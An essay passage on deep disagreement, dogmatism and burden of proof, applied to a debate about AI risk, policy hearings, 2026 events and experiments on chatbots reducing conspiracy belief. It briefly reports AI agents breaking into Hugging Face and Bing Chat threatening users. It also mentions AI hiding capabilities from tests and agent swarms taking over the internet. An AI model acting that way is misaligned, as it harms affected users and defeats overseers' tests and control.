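
### Hinges and deep disagreements

In the notes that became *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed Moore's claim to know that he had hands. He suggested that some propositions are exempt from doubt and that our questions and doubts depend on them, as a door depends on its hinges. If Ruth wonders whether Tom received her letter, she takes for granted that letters don't spontaneously cease to exist. She has probably never thought about this, and she would find it hard to investigate anything if she had to settle it first.

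Fogelin (2005) applies this idea to arguments in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985. Someone says he is taking a certain road to pick up the fish last. His companion says they should buy the groceries last, or the ice cream will melt. They can argue about this because they agree on so much else, including that fish should be fresh, that ice cream should be frozen, and how to settle disagreements. Similarly, two baseball fans who differ about last year's triples can look them up in the record book. People can show that an entry is mistaken, but if one fan asked why anybody should trust record books at all, Fogelin thinks the other would dismiss the question instead of answering it.

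In a deep disagreement, the parties also differ about what counts as evidence or good reasoning, and Fogelin thinks they then lack the conditions for an argument. In his main example, abortion, two people can agree on all the biological facts and on the sanctity of human life, and still disagree about whether a fetus is a person. If one of them believes the fetus has an immortal soul, that belief comes with a religious tradition and way of living. Wittgenstein imagined meeting people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. He wrote that we could give them some reasons, but "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", and he gave missionaries as an example.

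Fogelin points out that even insults need common ground. Calling someone pig-headed means that he clings to his view despite reasons of a kind he would take seriously on another subject. So if Ruth thinks her disagreement with Tom is deep, she has to stop calling him pig-headed.

Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that two people can rationally resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgement. He thinks they should do this if neither has any argument for their own basic principles over the other's. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Fogelin was asking for more than this. Two people who both suspend judgement have stopped disagreeing, but the question is still open, as Feldman admits, and they may have no more common ground than before.

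Another reply is that arguing isn't the only rational way to settle a dispute. Steuermann, for example, could still have played the piano for the man who called him a liar. Turner and Larry Wright (not the Wright mentioned earlier) distinguish Fogelin's modest claim, that argument can't resolve some disputes, from his more radical claim that no rational method can. The modest claim seems much easier to defend.

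The dispute about AI risk doesn't look especially deep. The sceptics and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study preferred different historical patterns, which comes close to a deep disagreement. But both groups treated the results of dangerous-capability tests as relevant, so they had at least one shared way of settling disagreements. Ruth and Tom also agree about bridges, smoke alarms and arithmetic. Fogelin warned that deep disagreements may be uncommon and that a disagreement can be heated without being deep.

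Ruth would gain little by calling the disagreement deep anyway. If it were, she would have no more claim to be right than Tom, and Feldman would tell them both to suspend judgement. She also can't treat the reports of AI laboratories as Fogelin treats record books. The reports are too new for generations of people to have relied on them, and some of them come from companies with a product to sell, so she has to answer the question "Why should I trust them?"

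### Kripke's paradox

A person who does know something seems to have an even better excuse for ignoring objections. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this thought into a paradox in a talk in 1972, which *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out step by step. Suppose again that you saw a full carton of milk in the fridge at breakfast and are now at work. Kripke's argument would go like this:

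1. You know that there is milk at home.
2. If there is milk at home, then any evidence that there isn't is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion.
3. So you know that any evidence against the milk is misleading.
4. If you know that an action will lead to something you want above all to avoid, you should resolve now not to do it.
5. What you want above all to avoid is gaining a false belief or losing a true one.
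6. So you should resolve now not to let any evidence against the milk influence you.

If your husband then sends you a photograph of an empty shelf, you should ignore it. You could protect everything you know in the same way, for ever. Most people think this would be absurd, but it is hard to say which line is wrong.

The best-known solution comes from Gilbert Harman, who pointed out that new evidence can make you lose knowledge. Once you have seen the photograph, you no longer know that there is milk at home, so you no longer know that the photograph is misleading. Kripke answered that his argument was about a resolution made in advance, while you still have the knowledge.

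*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts the conclusion and tries to make it less alarming. If all you care about is keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones, it need not be irrational to ignore evidence against something you know. But "should" has two senses here. In one sense, a dying woman should drink from a cup that contains a cure for every illness, even if she has no idea what is in it. In the same sense, people who know something should ignore the evidence against it, even though they may not know that they know it. If they do know that they know it, the paper allows that they may ignore the evidence deliberately.

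A false belief can feel just like knowledge. Suppose you have 100 beliefs that you would call knowledge, and 98 of them are true. If you ignore all contrary evidence, you will keep 98 true beliefs and 2 false ones. Suppose instead that you consider the evidence, and you find convincing evidence against 90% of the false beliefs and 1% of the true ones. On average you will correct 1.8 mistakes and lose about 1 true belief, which is slightly better than ignoring the evidence. But if you found convincing evidence against 3% of the true beliefs, you would lose about 2.9 of them, and ignoring the evidence would be better. This may be why Kripke later said that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational.

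The result is very different on a disputed subject. If only 70 of the 100 beliefs are true, then even at the worse rate you will correct 27 mistakes by listening and lose about 2 true beliefs. So it makes sense to ignore contrary evidence only on subjects where people are hardly ever wrong, and nobody has shown that they are hardly ever wrong about the future of AI.

### Arguments one may dismiss

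Jeremy Fantl defends a more limited sort of closed-mindedness in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that you can know that an argument is misleading even if every step seems compelling and you can't find the flaw. For example, Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a course because he must first cover half of it, then half of what is left, and so on without end. People knew that runners finished races long before anybody could explain what was wrong with his argument.

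Fantl says you shouldn't engage open-mindedly with an argument you know to be misleading, because that would mean being willing to lose confidence in something you know. Sometimes you shouldn't engage with it at all, since pretending that people might change your mind can be manipulative. He adds that knowing little about a field can help you keep your confidence, because your failure to find the flaw in an argument is then only weak evidence that there isn't one.

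This resembles Scott Alexander's refusal to let clever cranks persuade him, but Alexander relies on being unable to tell good arguments from bad ones, whereas Fantl's reader has to know something already. Fantl thinks that people can have such knowledge even on controversial subjects. Even if they can, Ruth can dismiss arguments this way only where she has that knowledge. She knows that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because both companies have said so and investigators have read the transcripts. If Tom shows her an ingenious argument that the break-in never happened, she can conclude that it contains a mistake without having to find it. She can't do the same with his best argument that such agents will never become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because she doesn't know that they will.

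### Whether Moore's reply works for a forecast

Tom could try Moore's method himself. He might say, "If your argument were right, there would be a serious chance that civilisation ends this century. There isn't. So your argument contains a mistake, and I don't have to find it." Many people react to AI risk in roughly this way, and it isn't stupid to do so.

McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, examines when such a reply has any force. Moore said he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than that any of the sceptic's assumptions was true. McPherson agrees that we have to compare the two, but he doesn't think feeling certain can settle it, because wishful thinkers feel certain too. He treats confidence as only indirect evidence and compares it to splitting a restaurant bill. If you and a friend get different totals and you both know she is much better at sums,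 you can accept hers without finding your mistake.

McPherson suggests five signs that the indirect evidence supports Moore, and finds that they give much less support to similar arguments in ethics. He doesn't discuss AI, but his signs are easy to apply to it.

| Sign | "I have hands" | "AI will cause a catastrophe" or "AI won't" |
|---|---|---|
| How confident are people in it? | Almost everyone is surer of it than of any argument against it. | Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. |
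| Do people without a philosophical theory deny it? | Hardly ever. | Many people deny each of them. |
| How much else would we have to give up if it were false? | Almost everything we believe about the world. | Some beliefs about technology, companies and governments. |
| Does it fit our clearest examples of knowledge? | It is one of them. | It is a forecast about something that has never happened. |
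| Could something other than the truth easily explain why people believe it? | No. | Yes. Worried people may want to feel important, and unworried people may want to sleep at night. |

Neither forecast does well on any of the five, so neither Ruth nor Tom can claim the confidence Moore had. Pryor's theory doesn't support their forecasts either, because it concerns perception and nobody has seen the future. A forecast about AI also depends on far more background knowledge than the belief about the petrol. Crispin Wright points out that someone could extend dogmatism beyond perception, so that observed regularities would directly justify predictions. But Pryor doesn't propose this, and it would work better for predictions about sunrises than for predictions about the first machine cleverer than its makers.

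Tom's reply is partly sensible. A surprising conclusion is a reason to look harder at the premises, and a person can reasonably suspect a mistake before finding it. But his probabilities have to be consistent. Suppose somebody offers him a four-step argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, and he says that each step is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it. He must then give the conclusion a probability of at least about 66 per cent. If he wants to stay at 1 per cent, he must give at least one step a probability of 32 per cent or less, because four steps that were all more probable than that would give more than 1 per cent. He may not know yet which step to doubt, but he can't keep saying that all four sound fine to him.

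Ruth can use Moore's narrower point, that failing to persuade someone doesn't show that your belief is unjustified. How much a rejection should lower her confidence depends on who is rejecting the argument. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her argument is good. A dogmatic sceptic rejects good and bad arguments alike, so his rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 80 per cent. A careful doubter might reject 40 per cent of good arguments and 90 per cent of bad ones. His rejection should lower her confidence to 64 per cent, and if a second careful doubter independently rejects the argument too, it should fall to about 44 per cent.

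Ruth may therefore disregard Tom's refusal only if she has other evidence that he would have refused whatever she said. If she treats the refusal itself as proof that he is dogmatic, she will stay at 80 per cent no matter how bad her argument is or how many careful people reject it.

### When to stop

Ruth can reasonably stop answering Tom when she has given her best reply to each of his objections, has asked him what would change his mind, and hears only objections she has already answered. She is a poor judge of her own replies, so she should also ask someone with no stake in the matter whether they were good. If Tom then tells her for the fourth time that the researchers rigged the test, and she has already offered him a test he could run himself, she can say that she has nothing to add, though this doesn't refute him.

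She would be wrong to treat the question as closed just because the conversation is over. Suppose Tom messages her a week later to say that two of the reports she relies on describe the same incident. If she deletes the message because it comes from Tom, she has resolved to ignore contrary evidence, as in Kripke's paradox, but about something she doesn't even know.

Setting a sceptic aside also goes wrong when an organisation does the same to everyone who sounds like him. If a safety organisation dismisses every critical letter as "denial", or a company dismisses every warning as "doom-mongering", it will miss the engineer who has found a real mistake or a real danger. The people it still listens to will mostly agree with one another, and they may feel surer of themselves without having learned anything.

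An organisation could guard against giving up on people too early by asking an outsider to pick 50 of the letters it ignored last year and having somebody answer them properly. If none leads to a correction, it can probably go on ignoring letters like those. If five do, it has been giving up too early.

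## How public debate about AI risk differs from philosophical argument

Suppose a legislature is considering the law Ruth wants, which would make AI companies pay for independent tests. It invites her and Tom to speak at a public hearing. They could repeat the arguments they have been having for months, but now two hundred people will be listening, the legislators will vote within weeks, and the law would bind Tom whether or not he agrees with it.

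### The audience

Health officials have a similar problem when they share a platform with someone who campaigns against vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises them in *How to respond to vocal vaccine deniers in public* (2016). WHO defines a vaccine sceptic as someone who follows the facts wherever they lead, a refuser as someone who has firmly decided against vaccines but can still consider other arguments, and a denier as someone whose mind no amount of evidence will change. WHO's denier is therefore a dogmatic sceptic about vaccines, and its sceptic is a doubter.

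The guide's main rule is that officials should address the public, not the denier. They will probably never persuade the denier, but they can inform undecided people and prepare those who already accept vaccines for the arguments they will hear. In its summary of the guide, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia points out that trying to convert the denier can also worry others in the audience. WHO says its advice has little relevance to private conversations, such as one with an anxious parent.

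Ruth shouldn't spend her ten minutes at the hearing on Tom's fourth complaint about the rigged test. A nurse in the audience may want to know what the law would cost, and she won't find out if Ruth uses the time to answer Tom. Someone like van Inwagen's neutral agnostic is probably there too, and Ruth can speak to her directly.

Ruth can't use all of WHO's advice, however. WHO tells officials to emphasise that they represent a scientific consensus, but Ruth has no such consensus behind her. If she says scientists agree that AI may kill everyone, Tom can name famous researchers who deny it, and the audience will be right to trust her less. She could truthfully say that most of the experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

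WHO tells speakers to expose a vaccine denier's techniques as well as correct the facts. One technique is to change the subject whenever an argument is going badly. Ruth may fairly point out that Tom has dropped one objection and moved to another. But health officials have strong evidence that the vaccine is safe, while Ruth's evidence is much less conclusive. If she calls Tom a denier, the many people in the audience who share his doubts may also think she means them.

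### Waiting is also a decision

Tom tells the legislators to wait until the evidence is in. Like a philosopher, they could reasonably suspend judgement until then. But if they don't vote for the law, they are choosing to let companies go on releasing systems without independent tests in the meantime.

AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on advice from more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, calls this the "evidence dilemma". The first edition, published in January 2025, said that if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, a government that had waited might find it impossible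 to reduce the risk at all.

Waiting can be reasonable despite the dilemma. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new kind of AI has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a law costing $10 billion would make it safe. Without the law, a dangerous system would eventually do $200 billion of damage, with a 30 per cent chance of doing it in the next two years.

| What the legislature does | Expected cost |
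|---|---|
| Never passes the law | $20 billion |
| Passes the law now | $10 billion |
| Waits two years for a study that settles the question, then passes the law only if the danger is real | $7 billion |
| Waits two years without a study, then passes the law anyway | $16 billion |

In the third row, the legislature loses money only if the danger is real, in which case it faces $60 billion of expected damage during the wait and $10 billion for the law. The chance of that is one in ten, so the expected cost is $7 billion. Waiting for the study is therefore the cheapest choice unless the chance of damage during the wait rises above 45 per cent. Waiting without a study is worse than acting at once, so the legislators should ask Tom who will collect the evidence before they take his advice.

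### Whether calls for evidence serve delay

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that governments that demand too much of it before acting will find it harder to get that evidence.

Public debate about AI risk differs from philosophical argument partly because companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and it sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could not learn much from the failure.

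A good record can mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this success helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. After nine successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession still gives the next flight a 1 in 11 chance of failing.

They also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite the reader to guess the source of each. One comes from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter about AI from members of Congress.

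The quiz shows less than it seems to, because people who ask for evidence use much the same words whether or not the evidence exists, so the wording has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The tobacco companies' defenders were wrong because researchers had already linked smoking to cancer, and nobody could have learned that from the defenders' wording. The legislators should ask Tom what evidence would be enough and how anyone could get it. If he can answer, he may just be cautious, but if every answer leads to another delay, they have a better reason to be suspicious.

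Casper and colleagues propose a way to regulate AI before its risks are well understood. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring ingredient labels is process regulation. They accept that a poor understanding of the risks can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information.

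Their list of 15 measures includes registering powerful models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers, and having independent outsiders assess the risks. In February 2025, none of the seven governments they compared fully required the independent assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise calls for policymakers to set up developer reporting that would generate evidence.

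Process rules do create work, though. Casper and colleagues say the harm from making a company do unnecessary paperwork is practically negligible compared with the risks from AI. This is probably true of Google, but Tom's business has nine employees, and one of them would have to fill in the forms. Somebody also has to decide what companies should report, which requires some prior idea of which risks matter.

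### The case against acting on weak evidence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They think forecasters can base a probability on the record of similar events, as car insurers do, on a well-understood physical theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, or, failing those, on their own judgement. An AI catastrophe has no close precedents, and no reliable theory predicts one, so the published probabilities rest on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor say that putting a number on such speculation makes it look more scientific than it is.

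People who want concrete evidence of a catastrophic risk before the government acts grant that by the time it exists, it may be too late. But they argue that a government has to set priorities, and it doesn't spend much on preventing an alien invasion. Acting on a guess can also do harm. If the legislature requires every company to use a particular safety test that turns out to be useless, honest companies will waste money on it, dishonest ones will use their certificates to reassure customers, and the test's manufacturer will lobby to keep the law.

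Ruth can reply that if nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, Tom can't say it is small enough to ignore, or be sure that a restriction would make matters worse. The comparison with aliens also favors Tom too much, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Ruth's law might qualify, because independent tests would also catch ordinary faults that let criminals steal data. A long halt to AI development would not, because it would be extremely expensive and worthwhile only if the risk were fairly high.

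They are closer to Casper and colleagues than the titles of their papers suggest. Both could support a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents. They mainly disagree about costly, hard-to-reverse measures, for which it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence.

### Who has to prove what

Sinnott-Armstrong found no satisfactory rule for assigning the burden of proof in philosophy, but in regulation a legislature can decide who bears it. In most countries, a company must show a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. American chemicals law long required the government instead to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk. Although asbestos causes cancer, a court in 1991 threw out most of a ban on it that the Environmental Protection Agency had spent about ten years preparing.

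The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator tests 100 new AI systems and gets a clear answer for 80 of them. Of the other 20, 18 are harmless and 2 are dangerous, but nobody can tell which. All 20 go on sale if the regulator has to prove danger, whereas none do if developers have to prove safety, and the public loses 18 useful products. Requiring developers to prove safety is better if one dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm as one harmless release does good.

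The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a system's dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. When the regulator has to prove danger, a company can benefit from not investigating thoroughly. A company that must prove safety has to investigate, although it may still be tempted to hide what it finds. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Someone independent therefore also needs to check the company's evidence.

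Putting the burden of proof on developers can also amount to a ban if the standard is impossible to meet. A system that hides its danger could still pass its tests, so companies would have to stop work if the law required them to prove that a system could never deceive anyone. The law needs to specify an acceptable level of risk and what evidence counts, and Tom is entitled to ask Ruth for both.

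### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

The legislators could write down what they will do if certain evidence appears, without settling today whether AI is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out this idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* in 2024. In his main example, if an AI model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users can't easily get such help from it. A developer that couldn't yet do this would have to delay the release.

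If-then commitments require safeguards only if a model crosses a set line, so people can support the same rule while disagreeing about how likely that is. Suppose the safeguards would cost $5 billion. Tom puts the chance of a model crossing the line within three years at 1 per cent, so he expects the rule to cost $50 million on average. Ruth puts the chance at 25 per cent, so she expects it to cost $1.25 billion, which she thinks is worth paying. If Tom is right, the safeguards will probably never be required. If he opposes the rule anyway, legislators may doubt that he is as sure of his estimate as he claims.

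This is like the exercise in which Ruth and Tom each wrote down what would change their estimates, except that here the evidence leads to action instead of a change of mind. That is a great advantage with a dogmatic sceptic, because the safeguards will come into force even if Tom says the testers rigged the result. The legislators therefore have to decide beforehand who will run the test and who will settle disputes about it, preferably while nobody knows which side will dislike the result.

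The trigger has to come early enough to be useful. A rule that tightens security after an AI has stolen a billion dollars would be too late for the victims. A test is little use if the AI can recognise it and hide what it can do. A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment when the evidence becomes inconvenient, which is harder to do with a law, though people can lobby to change it.

### Whether a law needs Tom's agreement

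Tom might tell the hearing that the legislature has no right to force this law on him for reasons he rejects. Defenders of public justification think his objection has some merit. Rawls held that, at least on basic political questions, citizens should use state power over one another only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Reasonable citizens, in his sense, offer one another fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept that honest people will keep disagreeing about hard questions, partly because the evidence is often conflicting and difficult to weigh.

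Jonathan Quong develops this view in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He thinks the state has to justify its laws to citizens who accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. It doesn't have to justify them to someone who rejects this, such as a man who wants to take the vote away from a minority, although that man keeps his own vote and his right to a fair trial.

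Quong uses "unreasonable" as a moral term. Tom may be bad at judging evidence, but he treats other people fairly, so he is reasonable in Quong's sense and the law needs a justification that he could accept. That doesn't let him veto a law just by rejecting its justification. Rawls allows people to appeal to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". If Tom denied that lead harms children, the state could still use the evidence to justify a ban on lead paint.

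Someone who rejects science altogether can ask why it should set the standard when he never agreed to it. One possible answer is that people can't share a water supply fairly without a shared way of finding out what is in the water, so anyone who wants fair cooperation has a reason to accept one. If he would rather drink from a well, the argument doesn't apply to him, but he still can't decide what other people drink.

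Rawls's restriction is a bigger problem for Ruth when the risk is from AI, because experts disagree so widely about the probability of a catastrophe that she can't justify a law by her own estimate of 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this matters most when a policy burdens some people more than others, as restricting freely available AI models would burden the people who depend on them.

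Yet having no law isn't neutral between Ruth and Tom. If a company releases a dangerous system, Ruth bears part of the risk, and the optimism behind the release is as controversial as her pessimism. Her law can be justified without either view. The justification needs only two premises, that informed people disagree about the danger and that companies are poor judges of their own products, and Tom already believes the second.

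### The argument of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the best-known call for more caution came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had greatly sped up progress since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

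He proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want to stop training new models.

Amodei explains what changed his mind better than most people do. He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But his most alarming forecast is hard to test. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable" of taking over the entire internet. If this hasn't happened by September 2027, he can still say it could have. It would be easier to hold him to an if-then commitment.

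Two days later, President Trump rejected the idea. MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'* reports that he called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX." According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. In the same post, he said that the government already had tremendous power over the companies, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

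Only the "hoax" claim is about whether AI is dangerous. Somebody who thought AI extremely dangerous could still believe that a slowdown would help China or that existing laws were strong enough. To answer those points, Ruth would need to know about Chinese AI companies and American law. In a seminar she could take the claims one at a time, but at a public hearing she faces them all at once, and if she answers only the first, the audience may think she has conceded the others.

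Trump's posts are a poor guide to what he would do. They make him sound like a dogmatic sceptic, but on 29 September he gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a safety agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

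A philosopher would want to know whether Trump had come to believe in the risk, but the accord didn't require him to. The people who welcomed it gave different accounts of what it had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Such vagueness makes it easier for people to sign, but they will have to return to their disagreement when somebody asks what one of the four layers requires.

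According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

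These milestones make it easier to check whether the companies are keeping their word. But they are only dates for setting up checks, and they don't specify what a company must do if its auditor finds a dangerous model. Each company also hires its own auditor, and under these terms no company has to prove to a regulator that a system is safe before releasing it.

### Money on both sides

Tom suspected AI researchers of raising the alarm for money and attention, and members of Trump's administration said similar things about Amodei and his allies. Vice President Vance told reporters that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies begged the government to regulate them. Sacks told the companies to slow down if they were scared, but to stop pretending to be purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous legal claims. He also wrote, "I don't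 see what you see in the lab", which is a good argument for making companies report what they see, whatever one thinks of their motives.

Critics of the administration's approach were also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. He adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect established companies by ruining new ones. It also notes that Karnofsky, who proposed if-then commitments, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister.

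The people who dismissed the warnings also had interests. AP reports that building AI infrastructure had accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term, and that share prices slipped at the prospect of a slowdown. Trump's party was also about to face congressional elections.

If the audience ignored everyone with a stake in the debate, it would have almost nobody left to listen to. It could instead ask what each speaker stood to lose by making a statement. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers might have included the warning even if they thought the danger remote. The warning may therefore have been less damaging to the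 company than it appears.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety. That is stronger evidence of real concern, because the delay could cost OpenAI money. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked.

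Evaluators could give the public something better than guesses about sincerity, as long as they are independent. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that evaluators who depend on the industry will end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn will apply for engineering jobs there. A legislature could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluators itself, paying them from a fee charged to all AI companies, and making them wait a few years before working for a company they had inspected.

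Both sides also spent money on the November elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, which wants stricter regulation and has received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Altman had supported Amodei's call to slow down less than two months earlier.

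In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Ruth might quote this at the hearing, but voters were also worried about jobs, schools and data centres, and could have given that answer without believing in a catastrophe. Public First supported 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won, and Leading the Future supported 48, of whom 41 won. But Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, so nobody can tell from these results which side's argument voters preferred.

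## What experiments show about changing minds

Experiments can test whether an argument changes minds because researchers control who hears it. Elections can't, because nobody controls what voters hear. In an experiment, researchers give the argument to some people, chosen at random, and something irrelevant to the rest, then compare the two groups. Several teams have done this with people who have a reputation for ignoring evidence, and their results can help someone decide whether to keep arguing with such a person.

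### Talking to people who believe conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often treated conspiracy theories as the standard example of belief that resists evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the facts offered to believers had been too general. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake may have a particular photograph in mind, and a leaflet that never mentions it gives him little reason to reconsider. On a popular rival account, people believe conspiracy theories because they want to feel safe, in control or special, so facts should make little difference.

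In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model that had been given their reasons and told to talk them out of the theory. A control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Confidence fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not noticeably faded.

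In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* points out that most of those who had the discussion still believed their theory afterwards. The article also quotes the psychologist Robbie Sutton, who thinks the longings behind such beliefs remain.

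In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about it in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data that September, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Belief still fell by about 20 per cent. The exact figures above come from the original version. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students got the same result in two experiments of their own.

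Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a Dutch and German team, found a smaller effect on a subject closer to people's lives. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, they had people argue with a chatbot about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by about 8 points more than the control group's, and 12 per cent of them went from belief to doubt, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the controls.

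### Whether the facts or the tailoring did the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments, with 2,193 people, to find out why the conversations worked. In the first, they changed one feature at a time. The effect held up when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, called the conversation a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or told the AI to inform people and not try to persuade them. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without using evidence or arguments. In the second experiment, a single message written for each person also worked, so the back-and-forth wasn't essential.

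That single message still answered the person's own reasons. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing untailored facts in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited people who suspected a conspiracy behind the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Some discussed their suspicions with an AI, some read a list of the known facts, and others chatted about something else. Discussing their suspicions reduced people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with the last group, while reading the list reduced it by only about 1.

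The AI did more than deliver relevant facts, so tailoring may not explain the whole difference. Days after the Trump shooting, hardly anyone knew anything about the gunman's motives, so the AI relied less on evidence than it did with older conspiracy theories, and more on asking questions and urging people not to jump to conclusions. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked with the AI about the first had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no clear effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

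A conversation doesn't always work better than written information. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) describes a randomised trial with parents deciding about the HPV vaccine. Parents who talked to a chatbot were not significantly more interested in further material than those who read ordinary public health information, though the results don't rule out a sizeable difference.

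If Ruth sends Tom a list of fifteen AI incidents, she is giving him the fact sheet. She would probably do better to ask why he thinks the researchers rigged the test, and then check whether they did.

### Whether distrust blocks the effect

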